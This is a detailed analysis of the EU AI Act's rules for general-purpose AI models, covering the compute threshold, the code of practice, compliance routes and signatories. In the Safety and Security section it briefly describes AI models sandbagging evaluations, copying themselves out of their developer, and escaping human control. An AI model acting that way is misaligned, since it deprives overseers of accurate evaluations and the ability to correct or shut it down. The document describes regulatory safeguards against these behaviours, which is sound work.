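Kaplan's figures are a reason to lean toward the low end for 2027. If most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and outsiders have overestimated other companies' models in the same way, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the trend implied. Such errors affect the count at 10^25 less, because a model that outsiders put at 10^26 would still be at 2.5 times the EU threshold if it took only a quarter of that compute.

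Classifying many models as risky burdens the providers of mid-level models, which have to run the same evaluations as the leaders, and the AI Office, which has to supervise them all. One argument for a low threshold is that older models may still be dangerous. Another is that providers can contest the classification, but each challenge requires evidence and a Commission decision. With 200 models in the class, this would be a slow way to correct a threshold that is too low.

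### The Commission's power to change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware efficiency as developments that might require this. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability, while cheaper computation increases the number of large training runs, which is a reason to raise it. The reference to the state of the art favours adjusting the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, whose training compute has so far risen.

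The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object to the act, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission sent them a delegated act on 1 February 2027, the act would take effect at the beginning of May at the earliest, unless both told the Commission sooner that they had no objection.

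The review of the threshold has moved slowly. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism.

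LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities but ranked the systemic-risk criteria lower. A new threshold therefore looked more likely in the short term than new benchmarks. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. No delegated act was public by early December 2026, and the Commission still describes the threshold as under review.

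The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published studies by outside researchers on measuring compute and on reach, but it has apparently not recommended a new threshold itself. Epoch AI's list gives some idea of the effect of a higher threshold. The table covers the 25 models on the list that have a numerical estimate of training compute.

| Threshold, in FLOP | Models at or above it | Examples that would drop out |
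|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | GPT-4, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | 2 | GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth |

Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would exclude both models from Mistral, a French company and the only European developer on the list. It would also exclude GPT-4, which few people would now call advanced. At 10^26, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Tripling the threshold would remove many models that have fallen behind, but raising it tenfold would leave the Commission to find and designate most of the leading models itself.

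### Alternatives to a fixed number

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, would rise automatically as developers trained larger models. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 new models would exceed that level in 2030, so the threshold would still cover few models. But a developer would need to know its competitors' compute, which they rarely publish, and one wasteful run could raise the threshold for everyone. A tenth of Grok-3's compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold at that level would exclude GPT-4o.

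The European Commission has mentioned the possibility of additional thresholds. These could separate a model that barely exceeds 10^25 FLOP from one with fifty times as much, although Article 55 currently sets the same duties for both. Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for more efficient algorithms. This would correct for the problem that Ho and colleagues measured, but regulators would need an agreed efficiency figure for each developer, and most of the evidence for it is trade secrets.

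In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers to use in setting limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, with lower scores indicating better prediction. It reflects efficiency gains that training compute does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure.

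A perplexity limit has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. Kaplan points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, so it would push developers toward that stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the limit, because a model that never uses the letter Z could predict ordinary text badly and still be extremely capable. They would accept the limit as one measure among several. Companies also measure perplexity on different texts, which makes their figures difficult to compare, and they could only forecast a model's perplexity before training it.

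Capability benchmarks come closest to measuring the high-impact capabilities that Article 51 is about. The Commission can add them by delegated act, and they would catch a small, efficient model that the compute threshold misses. They work best as a second check after training, because a developer notifying the Commission of a planned run does not yet have benchmark results. The compute threshold does not have to identify every risky model if something else catches the ones it misses. At present, catching those models depends on the Commission designating them itself.

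### Checking what providers declare

Because providers report their own compute, the AI Office needs some way to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* separates the problem into three questions: whether the reported figure is accurate, whether the provider has disclosed all relevant runs, and whether it has avoided the threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across reporting boundaries. A regulator can check a reported figure against the formulas, but it can't do this for a run that nobody reported.

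In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter on AI safety to the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

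Public estimates cannot verify a provider's declaration for a model near the threshold. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 1.5 × 10^25. An outside estimate with a typical error of a factor of 2.2 could not show that the declaration is false. It might expose a provider that declared 9 × 10^24 after using 9 × 10^25, but a much more efficient method could also explain the gap between the estimate and the declaration, and Kaplan's statement makes such explanations more believable. For models like the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out, whether the model is treated as above the threshold depends on what the provider declares.

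To improve verification, the AI Office could start by asking for records that are hard to invent afterwards, such as training logs, chip-hours and token counts. It would need these to compare two estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommended. If the provider rented its chips, the cloud company's bills would be a second source. A company that trains in its own data centre has no such outside record, though its electricity use would at least put an upper limit on how much computing it could have done.

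Some developers may voluntarily let outsiders examine their compute use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company and let them monitor, among other things, how it allocates its compute. Such access would make the compute figure a provider declares more credible, but a provider that wanted to hide a training run would have little reason to offer it.

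## What the code of practice contains and what legal weight it has

Articles 53 and 55 set out providers' duties in general terms. They require a provider to assess systemic risks, for example, without specifying how to test for them or what to send to the AI Office afterwards. The code of practice supplies this detail in 12 commitments, broken down into 40 measures. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

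### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders' groups and member states took part, according to the European Commission. The experts received over 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, as listed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

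Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the experts missed that date. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright law, attributes the delay to pushback from several stakeholders. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

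The code became shorter and less prescriptive over successive drafts. The second draft still had key performance indicators, which the chairs were refining at the time (Oliver, 2025, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and had 18 commitments, six more than the final code. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the final version also cut detail on what a provider's risk framework should include and relied more on general principles.

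An early draft of the copyright chapter included measures against infringing outputs at the level of the finished AI system. Model providers and civil society groups objected, and COMMUNIA argued that such measures would in effect require filters on what users could generate. The experts then tried a measure against outputs that resemble protected works, and later one against memorisation, in which a model stores passages from its training data. They dropped the memorisation measure partly because the term has no legal definition. Rightsholders and COMMUNIA both wanted a stronger commitment to respect opt-outs, and they largely got it in the final version.

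### Transparency: the Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter sets out how providers should keep the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. A signatory must record everything listed in the Model Documentation Form before placing a model on the market, but does not have to use the form itself. It must also update the record when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market. The chapter exempts open-source models that meet the Act's conditions, unless they carry systemic risk.

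The form is fairly short, recommending about 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on the training process. It marks whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers may receive each item. The table gives examples from the form, as published in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
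|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Categories of data source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
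| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream providers should receive their part of the documentation without asking. If they request more information because they need it to understand the model or meet their own duties under the Act, the signatory has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances. Authorities receive information only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and can ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities go through the AI Office, typically when they are checking a high-risk system that one company built on another company's model. All recipients must keep trade secrets confidential. The chapter encourages signatories to publish some of the documentation but does not commit them to it.

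The form is little help to a company that wants to modify someone else's model and needs to know whether the modification will use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. As a downstream provider, the company would not receive the compute figure or the number of training tokens, and it would see the parameter count only as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. It could request the compute figure, arguing that its own legal duties depend on it, but the original provider might refuse on the ground that the figure is a trade secret.

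### Copyright

Signatories agree to put the copyright policy that Article 53 requires in a single document and to make someone in the company responsible for it. The code encourages them to publish a summary of the policy but doesn't require them to publish any of it. Four further measures set out what the policy must cover.

Two of them apply when a signatory, or someone acting for it, crawls the web for training data. The crawler may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. It must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

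Signatories must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. The main one is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. Other protocols count if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that robots.txt is controversial because its designers did not intend it for reserving rights. For instance, a musician whose songs are on a streaming platform does not control the platform's robots.txt file. But rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement, and one researcher has listed six alternatives.

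The measure on outputs requires signatories to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Open-source licences cannot restrict use in this way, so providers of open models must instead warn users against infringement in the documentation.

Finally, signatories name a contact for rightsholders and give them a way to complain. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, another law firm's summary, notes that these complaints concern breaches of the chapter. A novelist can therefore complain that a company's crawler ignored her publisher's robots.txt file, but to get compensation for the use of her book, she has to go to court or negotiate with the company.

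### Safety and Security: one model from plan to release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for managing systemic risk. Most of them produce a document or contribute to one. The developer in the earlier example notified the Commission on 25 January 2027 of its 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP run. Suppose it has signed this chapter, has no earlier framework and plans to release the model on 6 September. Suppose also that criminals use the model in a serious cyberattack in December.

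| Date | Event | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Developer notifies the Commission | Notification |
| 22 February 2027 | Four weeks after notification | Internal approval of the Safety and Security Framework |
| 1 March 2027 | Five business days later, as pre-training starts | Framework sent to the AI Office |
| March to August 2027 | Training and testing | Lighter evaluations, then the full risk assessment |
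| 6 September 2027 | Release | Safety and Security Model Report |
| 6 December 2027 | Five days after the developer learns of the model's role in the attack | Initial incident report |
| 3 January 2028 | Four weeks later, with the incident unresolved | Intermediate incident report |
| 6 March 2028 | Six months after the Model Report | Updated Model Report |
| 20 March 2028 | 60 days after the developer resolves the incident on 20 January | Final incident report |
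| 6 September 2028 | A year after release | Assessment of the Framework |

#### The Framework

The Framework is the company's general plan for managing systemic risk, and it can cover several models. It describes when during development the company will run quick, mostly automated tests, for example each time training compute doubles. It explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards are needed at each level of risk, and when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached so far. If governments or other outsiders can influence whether the company proceeds with a model, the Framework must describe how.

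The developer in the example has to approve its Framework a week before training starts, when it can only forecast the model's capabilities. Companies without an existing framework can consult the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on this chapter.

#### Identifying risks and deciding what is acceptable

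Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. For each risk it identifies, it develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number if the method is state of the art.

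The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable and defined at least partly by what the model can do. For each risk, the developer must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose the developer's top tier for cyberattacks begins when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated break-ins. The developer applies a safety margin of ten percentage points, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. A model that scores 42% therefore counts as having reached the top tier, and the developer needs the safeguards that its Framework prescribes for that tier.

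If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withhold the model. The developer itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum level of risk, so two signatories could reach different conclusions about equally capable models. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the chapter does not require it to approve a model before release.

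#### Evaluations and outside evaluators

For the full assessment, testers have to go beyond benchmark scores and match the performance a relevant attacker could get from the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. They also have to guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

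Qualified evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the developer must also test the model. If the developer cannot find any despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. In the example, a call that opened on 10 May would close around 7 June. Evaluators who started a week later would finish in mid-July, leaving about eight weeks to fix problems and repeat tests. A developer that first considers outside evaluators in August would probably have to delay the release.

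Anthropic signed the code and has published a plan that goes further in one respect, by embedding outside evaluators in the company. The chapter mainly requires outsiders to evaluate particular models, whereas embedded evaluators could notice a risky project before it had produced a model to test.

To continue outside testing after release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days.

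A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different risk. A model that reached the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption saves developers from repeating the same work for every smaller model, but its reliability depends on how well the reference model was examined.

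#### Security

Signatories also protect the model's parameters from theft until they delete them or publish them for download. Each company chooses which attackers to defend against, but these must include insiders and a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The chapter does not name state intelligence services in this minimum, but a company that expects them to attack should include them. The chapter also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, and calls for isolated environments around models to prevent this. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt, since stealing it would give an attacker little.

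#### The Model Report

The Model Report documents this work. It describes the model and how the company intends it to behave, including its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and which developments would undermine that conclusion. It also includes any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluation results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can see what the scores are based on.

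The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, without redactions except where national security law requires them. It can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. In the example, the full report would arrive on 27 September, three weeks after the model went on sale. The developer would still have to send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the wider risks.

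The developer updates the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must finish the new assessment before it releases new tools for the model that materially change the model's abilities.

#### Incidents and responsibility

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

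| Harm | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The chapter requires companies to divide responsibility for all of this among four roles. A body such as a board committee oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and cannot also run research or products. Internal auditors or similar staff check whether the system works. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

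Some providers seem to have been uncertain about these roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment, found that this measure needed clarification more than the related ones on resources and risk culture, and added a detailed checklist.

### What following the code proves

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code is adequate. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), the Commission found that it adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Providers have since been able to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Signing is voluntary, and a company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefit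 of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

The code's legal effect is limited. It states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could find that a signatory had breached Article 55 even while accepting that it had followed every measure, but the Office would have to explain why a code it had called adequate was not enough in that case.

Only harmonised standards offer more protection than the code. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. A provider that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Article 53 lets providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard is published, but attaches the presumption only to the standard.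 The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) makes clear that the code does not carry this presumption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was therefore wrong when it wrote in July 2025 that signatories to the code get the presumption too.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose AI models and instead pointed providers to the code. Experience with high-risk AI systems suggests that standards would take years. The Commission requested standards for those systems in May 2023, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Since the Commission can also no longer give the code general validity, the code will probably keep its present status for some time.

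The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027 and may change the code's content. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to keep companies consistent in how they apply the code, according to the current version of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Complaints that the code is too weak

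Some companies and industry groups object that the code goes beyond the Act. Rightsholders and safety advocates make the opposite complaint.

#### Rightsholders

A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders wrote in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act's GPAI* that having no code would be better than adopting the third draft. STM is a trade association of academic publishers. The experts met some of the coalition's objections in the final version.

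| Objection to the third draft | Final code |
|---|---|
| Providers need only make "reasonable efforts" to avoid a narrow set of piracy sites | A firm commitment to exclude them, but still only sites that courts or authorities have recognised |
| Providers must recognise only robots.txt as an opt-out | They must also recognise other protocols that meet the conditions |
| Checks on datasets from third parties are too weak | No checks at all |
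| Providers need not disclose how they respect opt-outs | They publish information about their crawlers and the measures they use |
| Complaints can concern only breaches of the code | Unchanged |

A successor coalition of 40 organisations was still dissatisfied. Its *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, called the code, the guidelines and the template for training summaries a "missed opportunity" and accused the Commission of largely ignoring the people the copyright duties were meant to protect.

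The chair of the copyright group had defended the emphasis on robots.txt because it was the only international standard available. According to COMMUNIA, he also explained that the experts were considering dropping the checks on third-party datasets because every group of stakeholders had criticised them. The Commission answers that following the code does not replace compliance with copyright law. Under the chapter, rightsholders may still reserve their rights in any appropriate way, and they keep their claims over data that someone else collected. A publisher could therefore sue a signatory that trained on a pirated dataset, even if the company had followed every measure in the chapter.

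This answer protects rightsholders' legal position but does little to help them enforce their rights. A publisher can't sue unless it knows that its books were in the dataset, and without the checks the AI company itself is less likely to find out. Signatories can keep their copyright policy private, but they still have to publish information about their crawlers. COMMUNIA, which also regrets the loss of public disclosure, therefore overstates the change when it concludes that the final code abandoned all such commitments.

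#### Safety advocates and members of Parliament

Safety advocates complained during the drafting that the experts deferred too much to technology companies, as Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After publication, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed public transparency requirements and weakened risk assessment. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes. Benifei nevertheless credited the final text with important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

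According to the Commission, the code can help providers meet duties that the Act already imposes but cannot extend them. This explains why the experts could not, for example, add a ban on models above a certain level of risk. It is less convincing as a reason for the weaker requirements on transparency and risk assessment, since earlier drafts had asked for more under the same Act. The Commission acknowledged in its adequacy opinion that the code has no performance indicators, as CADE reports, but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now.

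The AI Office receives a great deal of information under those commitments, but the public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. In practice, the company is the first to judge what is necessary, and an outside researcher who suspects that the company's risk tiers are too lenient may have no way to check.

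## Signing the code, or showing compliance another way

Articles 53 and 55 apply to a provider whether or not it has signed the code. Signing changes how the provider shows the AI Office that it complies, and what the AI Office checks first. A signatory whose model meets the systemic-risk threshold must still notify the AI Office within two weeks through the EU SEND platform, like any other provider.

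### How a provider signs

A provider completes the Signatory Form, a Word document on the Commission's website, and emails it to the AI Office's mailbox for signatures. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for the signature of someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. Any company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or expects to, can sign. The published procedure mentions no check on whether the company has a model.

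Providers can sign the code at any time. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the code when the duties began on 2 August. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported that companies with a model already on the market "needed to sign" by then, but the Commission had only asked them to.

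A provider can sign some chapters of the code without signing others. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Commission describes no way to opt out of part of a chapter, so a provider apparently cannot sign a chapter while rejecting one of its measures.

Providers that have no systemic-risk model and do not plan to have one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter. If they do, the European Commission expects them to say which of their models they will apply it to.

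A signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission mentions no notice period or penalty, but a company that withdraws presumably has to meet the expectations for non-signatories from then on. It would be sensible for the company to prepare the report on its own measures before leaving.

Signing the current code does not commit a company to later versions. When the code changes, signatories receive the new text and an invitation to sign it. The Commission has not explained what happens to a signatory that does not sign the new version. Such a company could argue that the AI Office and the AI Board found the old text adequate, and the Commission could answer that it updated the code because the old measures were no longer adequate. This dispute could first arise with the review due by the summer of 2027.

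### Who is on the list

The Commission lists the signatories on its page about the code. xAI appears separately below the main list, so it is not in the table.

| Version of the list | Names | Joined | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | | |
| Early February 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA | None |
| September 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

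The middle row's date comes from *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a daily briefing on EU digital rules. It counted 29 signatories, one more than the 28 names, because it included xAI. The name re-inventa replaced Re-AuditIA between the first two versions, apparently for the same organisation.

The European Commission gives no reason why eight companies left the list of signatories. Some may have withdrawn their signatures, but the Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed, so a company could also leave the list and remain bound by its commitments. Others may have closed, or concluded that they do not provide a general-purpose model. No public evidence confirms this last explanation, but it would fit the timing. The Commission had let companies sign before they had a model, and the names disappeared in the months around the start of enforcement.

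The departures hardly affect the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have been on every version of the list. According to the February briefing, the majority of providers of the most advanced models on the EU market had signed, and Meta and the Chinese developers were the notable exceptions. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list in September.

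### The Signatory Taskforce

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it chairs to discuss with signatories how to apply the code. Membership is voluntary, and most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). A document called the Vademecum contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

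Taskforce members can exchange views on how to carry out the commitments, comment on guidance documents, and discuss new research and technical developments. They can also learn at meetings what the AI Office expects, and the Taskforce may gather views from third parties. Its role is advisory, and Werner mentions no power for members to amend the code or decide whether a company has followed it. The AI Office still holds its formal public consultations. It must convene the Taskforce at least once a year and can call more meetings on its own initiative or at members' request. It registers the meetings and publishes high-level summaries that leave out commercial secrets.

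The Taskforce has met more often than the minimum. By 17 July 2026 it had reached its fourth meeting, which CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* covers. The Taskforce discussed using data on how people use models after release, which could reveal risks that pre-release tests had missed. It also discussed the "marginal-risk clause", a passage in a company's safety framework on whether it may change its approach because a competitor has released a highly capable but possibly unsafe model. The AI Office told members that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards.

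It also discussed what signatories must publish about their web crawlers. Rightsholders should be able to get automatic notifications when that information changes, so updating a web page without notifying them would not be enough.

A developer outside the Taskforce can read the summaries, but it learns the AI Office's view later and in less detail, and it can't argue against that view in the Taskforce. This matters most for ambiguous wording, such as the code's references to "appropriate" or "proportionate" measures.

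### The two routes compared

The table sets out the differences, mostly as the European Commission describes them in its guidelines.

| | Signatory | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By alternative adequate means, which it chooses itself |
| What the AI Office concentrates on | Whether the provider follows the code | Whether the provider's own measures satisfy the Act |
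| Explanation of the measures | Mostly supplied by the code | Supplied by the provider, for example in a gap analysis |
| Requests for information and model access | Possible | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Fines | Commitments kept may reduce the amount | No comparable reduction mentioned |
| Signatory Taskforce | May join | Cannot join |
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Apply | Apply |
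| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Required | Required |

If a provider signs only some chapters, the first three rows apply to each chapter separately. xAI, for example, is a signatory to the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter.

The Commission advertises signing as a source of legal certainty. The law firm Crowell & Moring disagreed in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), because the code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The firm is right about the law, but signing gives a company a better idea of how the regulator will behave. A signatory knows which documents the AI Office will ask for first and what a satisfactory one contains, though it could still lose in court.

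The possible reduction in fines is also uncertain. The European Commission says it may, depending on the circumstances, treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has implemented them, but the guidelines set no percentage for the reduction. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €600 million, so even a small reduction could be worth more than the cost of following the code.

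Signing is also said to build trust because signatories will be open about their measures. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, offers a little evidence on how open they are. It covered 39 models, 18 of them from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories' models had an average transparency score of 27.6, against 26.3 for the others. They scored higher on information about use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but lower on training and data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on compute and energy (5.6% against 16.7%).

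One plausible reason is that the non-signatories released more models with downloadable weights, which takes a good deal of documentation. But the comparison is a poor test of the code, because signatories commit to giving most of this information to the AI Office and downstream providers, and an outside benchmark can hardly measure that.

### Alternative adequate means and the gap analysis

A provider that has not signed the code is expected to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission suggests, for example, a gap analysis that compares these measures with those in the code, but does not require one. A provider could instead go through Articles 53 and 55 duty by duty without mentioning the code.

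In practice, a provider would find it difficult to avoid comparison with the code, because the AI Office has already found the code adequate and will probably use it as a yardstick. Mätzler reports that the office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. That description leaves little room for a provider that considers the chapters themselves mistaken. But the code is one adequate way to comply, not a legal minimum, so a provider can do less than the code sets out on some point and still satisfy the Act. It can make that argument in its gap analysis.

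A provider also takes a risk by recording every way in which it does less than the code asks. If it lists these gaps without giving reasons, the AI Office could easily turn them into questions for its next request.

Providers submit the report through EU SEND. The European Commission says there that the report should cover how the provider "intends to comply", whereas the guidelines refer to measures already implemented. A careful report would cover both planned and completed measures and give a date for anything unfinished. Neither page sets a deadline, but the Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively whether or not they sign the code, so waiting for a formal request would be unwise.

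A provider can cite the relevant technical standards it has implemented as part of its evidence, and the AI Office may take them into account when it assesses matters such as cybersecurity, accountability and governance. Non-signatories can also consult the AI Office informally while they train a model. The Commission offers this help to all providers but has promised it to signatories in particular.

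### Signatories in the first year

Many companies signed the code within weeks of its publication, before they could have carried out all its measures. Stronger protection for a model's parameters, for instance, can take months to build. The European Commission therefore promised that, in the year from 2 August 2025, the AI Office would treat signatories with unfinished measures as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The office would not regard them as having broken their commitments or reproach them for violating the Act.

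The European Commission is more cautious in its separate questions and answers on signing, where it says only that the AI Office will not "necessarily" consider such a signatory to have broken its commitments. A company that had signed and then done nothing for a year would have had trouble relying on that wording.

The promise had limited practical value because the Commission could not yet fine any provider, whether or not it had signed, and Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative towards providers in general before enforcement began. Signatories mainly gained an assurance that the AI Office would not hold the delay against them.

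The leniency ended when enforcement started on 2 August 2026. The Commission confirmed the start of enforcement the next day in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that signs now may still ask for time, but it can't easily argue that the code is new. The Commission also plans to take into account that few outside model evaluators exist and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. This allowance has no fixed end date and applies whether or not a company has signed the code.

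### A small provider below the systemic-risk threshold

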